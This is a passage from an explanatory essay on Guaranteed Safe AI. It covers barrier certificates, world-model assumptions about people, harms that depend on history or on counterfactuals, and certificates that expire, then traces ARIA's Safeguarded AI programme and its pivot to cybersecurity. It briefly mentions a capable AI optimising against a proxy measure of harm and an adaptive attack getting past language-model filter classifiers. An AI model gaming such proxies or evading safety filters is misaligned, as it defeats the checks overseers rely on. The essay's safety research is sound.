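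The third reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, and a good reason to write the assumptions down. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, so the reply does not show that a useful guarantee is achievable.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what each person might do, without probabilities, and verifying the system against every possibility. This can work without a model of human psychology. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², and must be at rest whenever somebody touches it. The only assumption about people is that they move no faster than 2 m/s. The robot needs one second and 0.5 m to stop, and a person can cover 2 m in that time, so a gap of 2.5 m is enough whatever the person intends. A child running at 4 m/s would violate the assumption, and allowing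 for that speed would raise the gap to 4.5 m.

The robot example uses a physical limit on people's speed, but no comparable limit is known for what people might do after reading an AI's advice. If the world model allows every conceivable reaction, almost any message could lead to harm, and the verifier can approve the AI only if it says nothing. If the model excludes some reactions, somebody has to justify excluding them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, defends the approach. A critic asks in the comments how anyone would construct such a limit for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology.

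### Harms that are not sets of states

A barrier certificate needs a set of unsafe states, but some harms depend on the past as well as the present. For example, a patient's total X-ray dose can be harmful even if each X-ray is harmless by itself. An engineer can easily handle this by including the total dose in the state. The same method works for any harm that an engineer can recognise from a limited record of the past. If the harm is that something never happens, such as a medicine never arriving, there is no point at which it can be observed, but an engineer can set a deadline and treat missing it as unsafe.

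Specifications that compare outcomes are harder to certify because they need more variables. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an action causes harm if the outcome is worse than some normal level and another action would have led to a better one. Whether a medical AI harmed a patient who died then depends on what would have happened under a different treatment. An engineer can express this as a set of states by running two copies of the world model side by side, with the same chance events but different treatments. The unsafe set contains the pairs in which the patient is below the normal level under the actual treatment and worse off than under the alternative. Comparing against one alternative doubles the number of variables, and each further alternative adds another copy. With a limit of around ten variables, two copies leave about five to describe the patient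 in each.

Vague harms are even harder to specify. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed model of what happens to the people who follow it. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it. The framework also allows a neural network to decide what counts as harm inside an otherwise logical specification. The classifiers in the language-model filters had this role, and on one model an adaptive attack got past them about half the time.

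A more promising reply is to specify something that is easy to define. Engineers can formally define a collision and verify the whole car against that definition, even though nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, also co-authors of the framework paper, proposed in 2023 to build up from small components with physical proofs. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the pair's examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a certain time.

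Such specifications are credible because they are narrow, but a synthesiser that rejects every sequence on a list meets its specification even if it makes a dangerous sequence that nobody listed. Tegmark and Omohundro's components would therefore usefully block particular routes to harm, but they would not certify that an AI is safe in general.

### Dynamics that change over the years

A guarantee "for all time" also assumes that the rule of motion stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because this assumption can fail. In their example, a self-driving car may pass a million miles of testing, but human drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A certificate based on the old behaviour would fail for the same reason.

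If the change has a known limit, the proof can cover it like any other bounded model error. Otherwise, the guarantee no longer holds for all time, and the remaining option is a series of certificates that each cover a limited period, with new measurements between them.

A system that is safe under one certificate may not be safe under the next. Suppose this year's certificate assumes braking of 8 m/s² and next year's assumes 7 m/s². When the new certificate takes effect, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 26 m from the wall, is inside the old safe set, which requires 25 m, but outside the new one, which requires 28.6 m. The car may now be unable to stop in time, even though the old certificate was correct until it expired. Each certificate must therefore guarantee that, before it expires, the system reaches either the next one's safe set or a state that stays safe under both. A parked car on level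 ground is in such a state because its safety does not depend on the brakes, but a power grid has no equivalent state.

Dalrymple and colleagues rely on repeated verification and monitoring. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests the model. One critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore goes too far in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if there were really a guarantee.

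### Systems that are safe because they do nothing

A system can satisfy a pure safety specification by doing nothing. For example, a parked car never hits the wall, and a chatbot that never answers gives no bad advice. If the specification counts only harm that would not have happened without the AI, an inactive AI satisfies it by definition.

The technical answer is to require performance as well as safety. A safety filter already preserves some performance, since it changes the controller's action only when the barrier condition would otherwise fail. An engineer can also add tasks to the specification, such as keeping the reservoir above a certain level. Such requirements matter for systems where inaction is dangerous, such as a hospital's power supply.

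The economic objection is harder to answer. If a verifier approves only a few cautious actions, companies may prefer an unverified AI that does more. Hatfield-Dodds says that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. The critic who asked about human psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work such restricted systems could do. Settling this would take a certified controller that competes with ordinary ones on a real task, not just a theorem or a small benchmark. A British research programme set out to build such a controller.

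### ARIA's plan for verified controllers

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and put David Dalrymple in charge. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), divided the work into three areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as electricity grids and supply chains.

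The machine-learning team was to train a controller for an important complex system, at first in simulation, with a proven limit on the probability of harm. The controller also had to outperform controllers without a certificate and withstand disturbances better. Dalrymple named barrier certificates and supermartingales among the proofs that the programme's language should support.

The main controller's guarantees would have a time limit, and a backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over if verification failed. The scheme resembles the plans that end in an invariant set, although the thesis did not require the backup to be safe for all time.

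Dalrymple also addressed the economic problem with a simple model of competition between AI developers. In this model, cooperating on verified systems becomes rational for developers if those systems make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that he did not expect verified AI to match unrestricted AI at first.

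In April 2025, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare detailed plans, and a single organisation £18 million to carry out the machine-learning work. ARIA never awarded the £18 million.

Dalrymple explained why in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary models anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would find no team to fund.

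ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency attributes this to the pace of AI progress. The original plan had rested partly on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA considers false. It chose cybersecurity because it sees the need for guaranteed tools as most urgent there. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

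In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann redirects the £18 million to a larger open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs at scale. Ammann repeats the argument about rapid progress and adds a second reason for the change. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

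ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before its main phase began, and not because neural certificates had failed, so the decision provides no evidence for or against verified neural controllers. The new thesis still includes control barrier functions among the proofs the toolkit should handle. It describes neural certificates as "a promising alternative approach" for systems such as a power grid under neural control, where an ordinary proof may not be feasible. The toolkit is meant to store certificates with their world models and return counterexamples when a check fails. ARIA also funds Mirco Giacobbe's theoretical work on supermartingale certificates for more complex specifications.

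Cybersecurity avoids some of the modelling problems, although ARIA does not give this as a reason. A program's code is an exact rule for how its state changes, as long as the hardware works correctly, and "no outsider can read this key" is easier to specify than "no harm". Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software running on real machines, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Since 4 September 2026, ARIA has been accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team of attackers will test each verified system.
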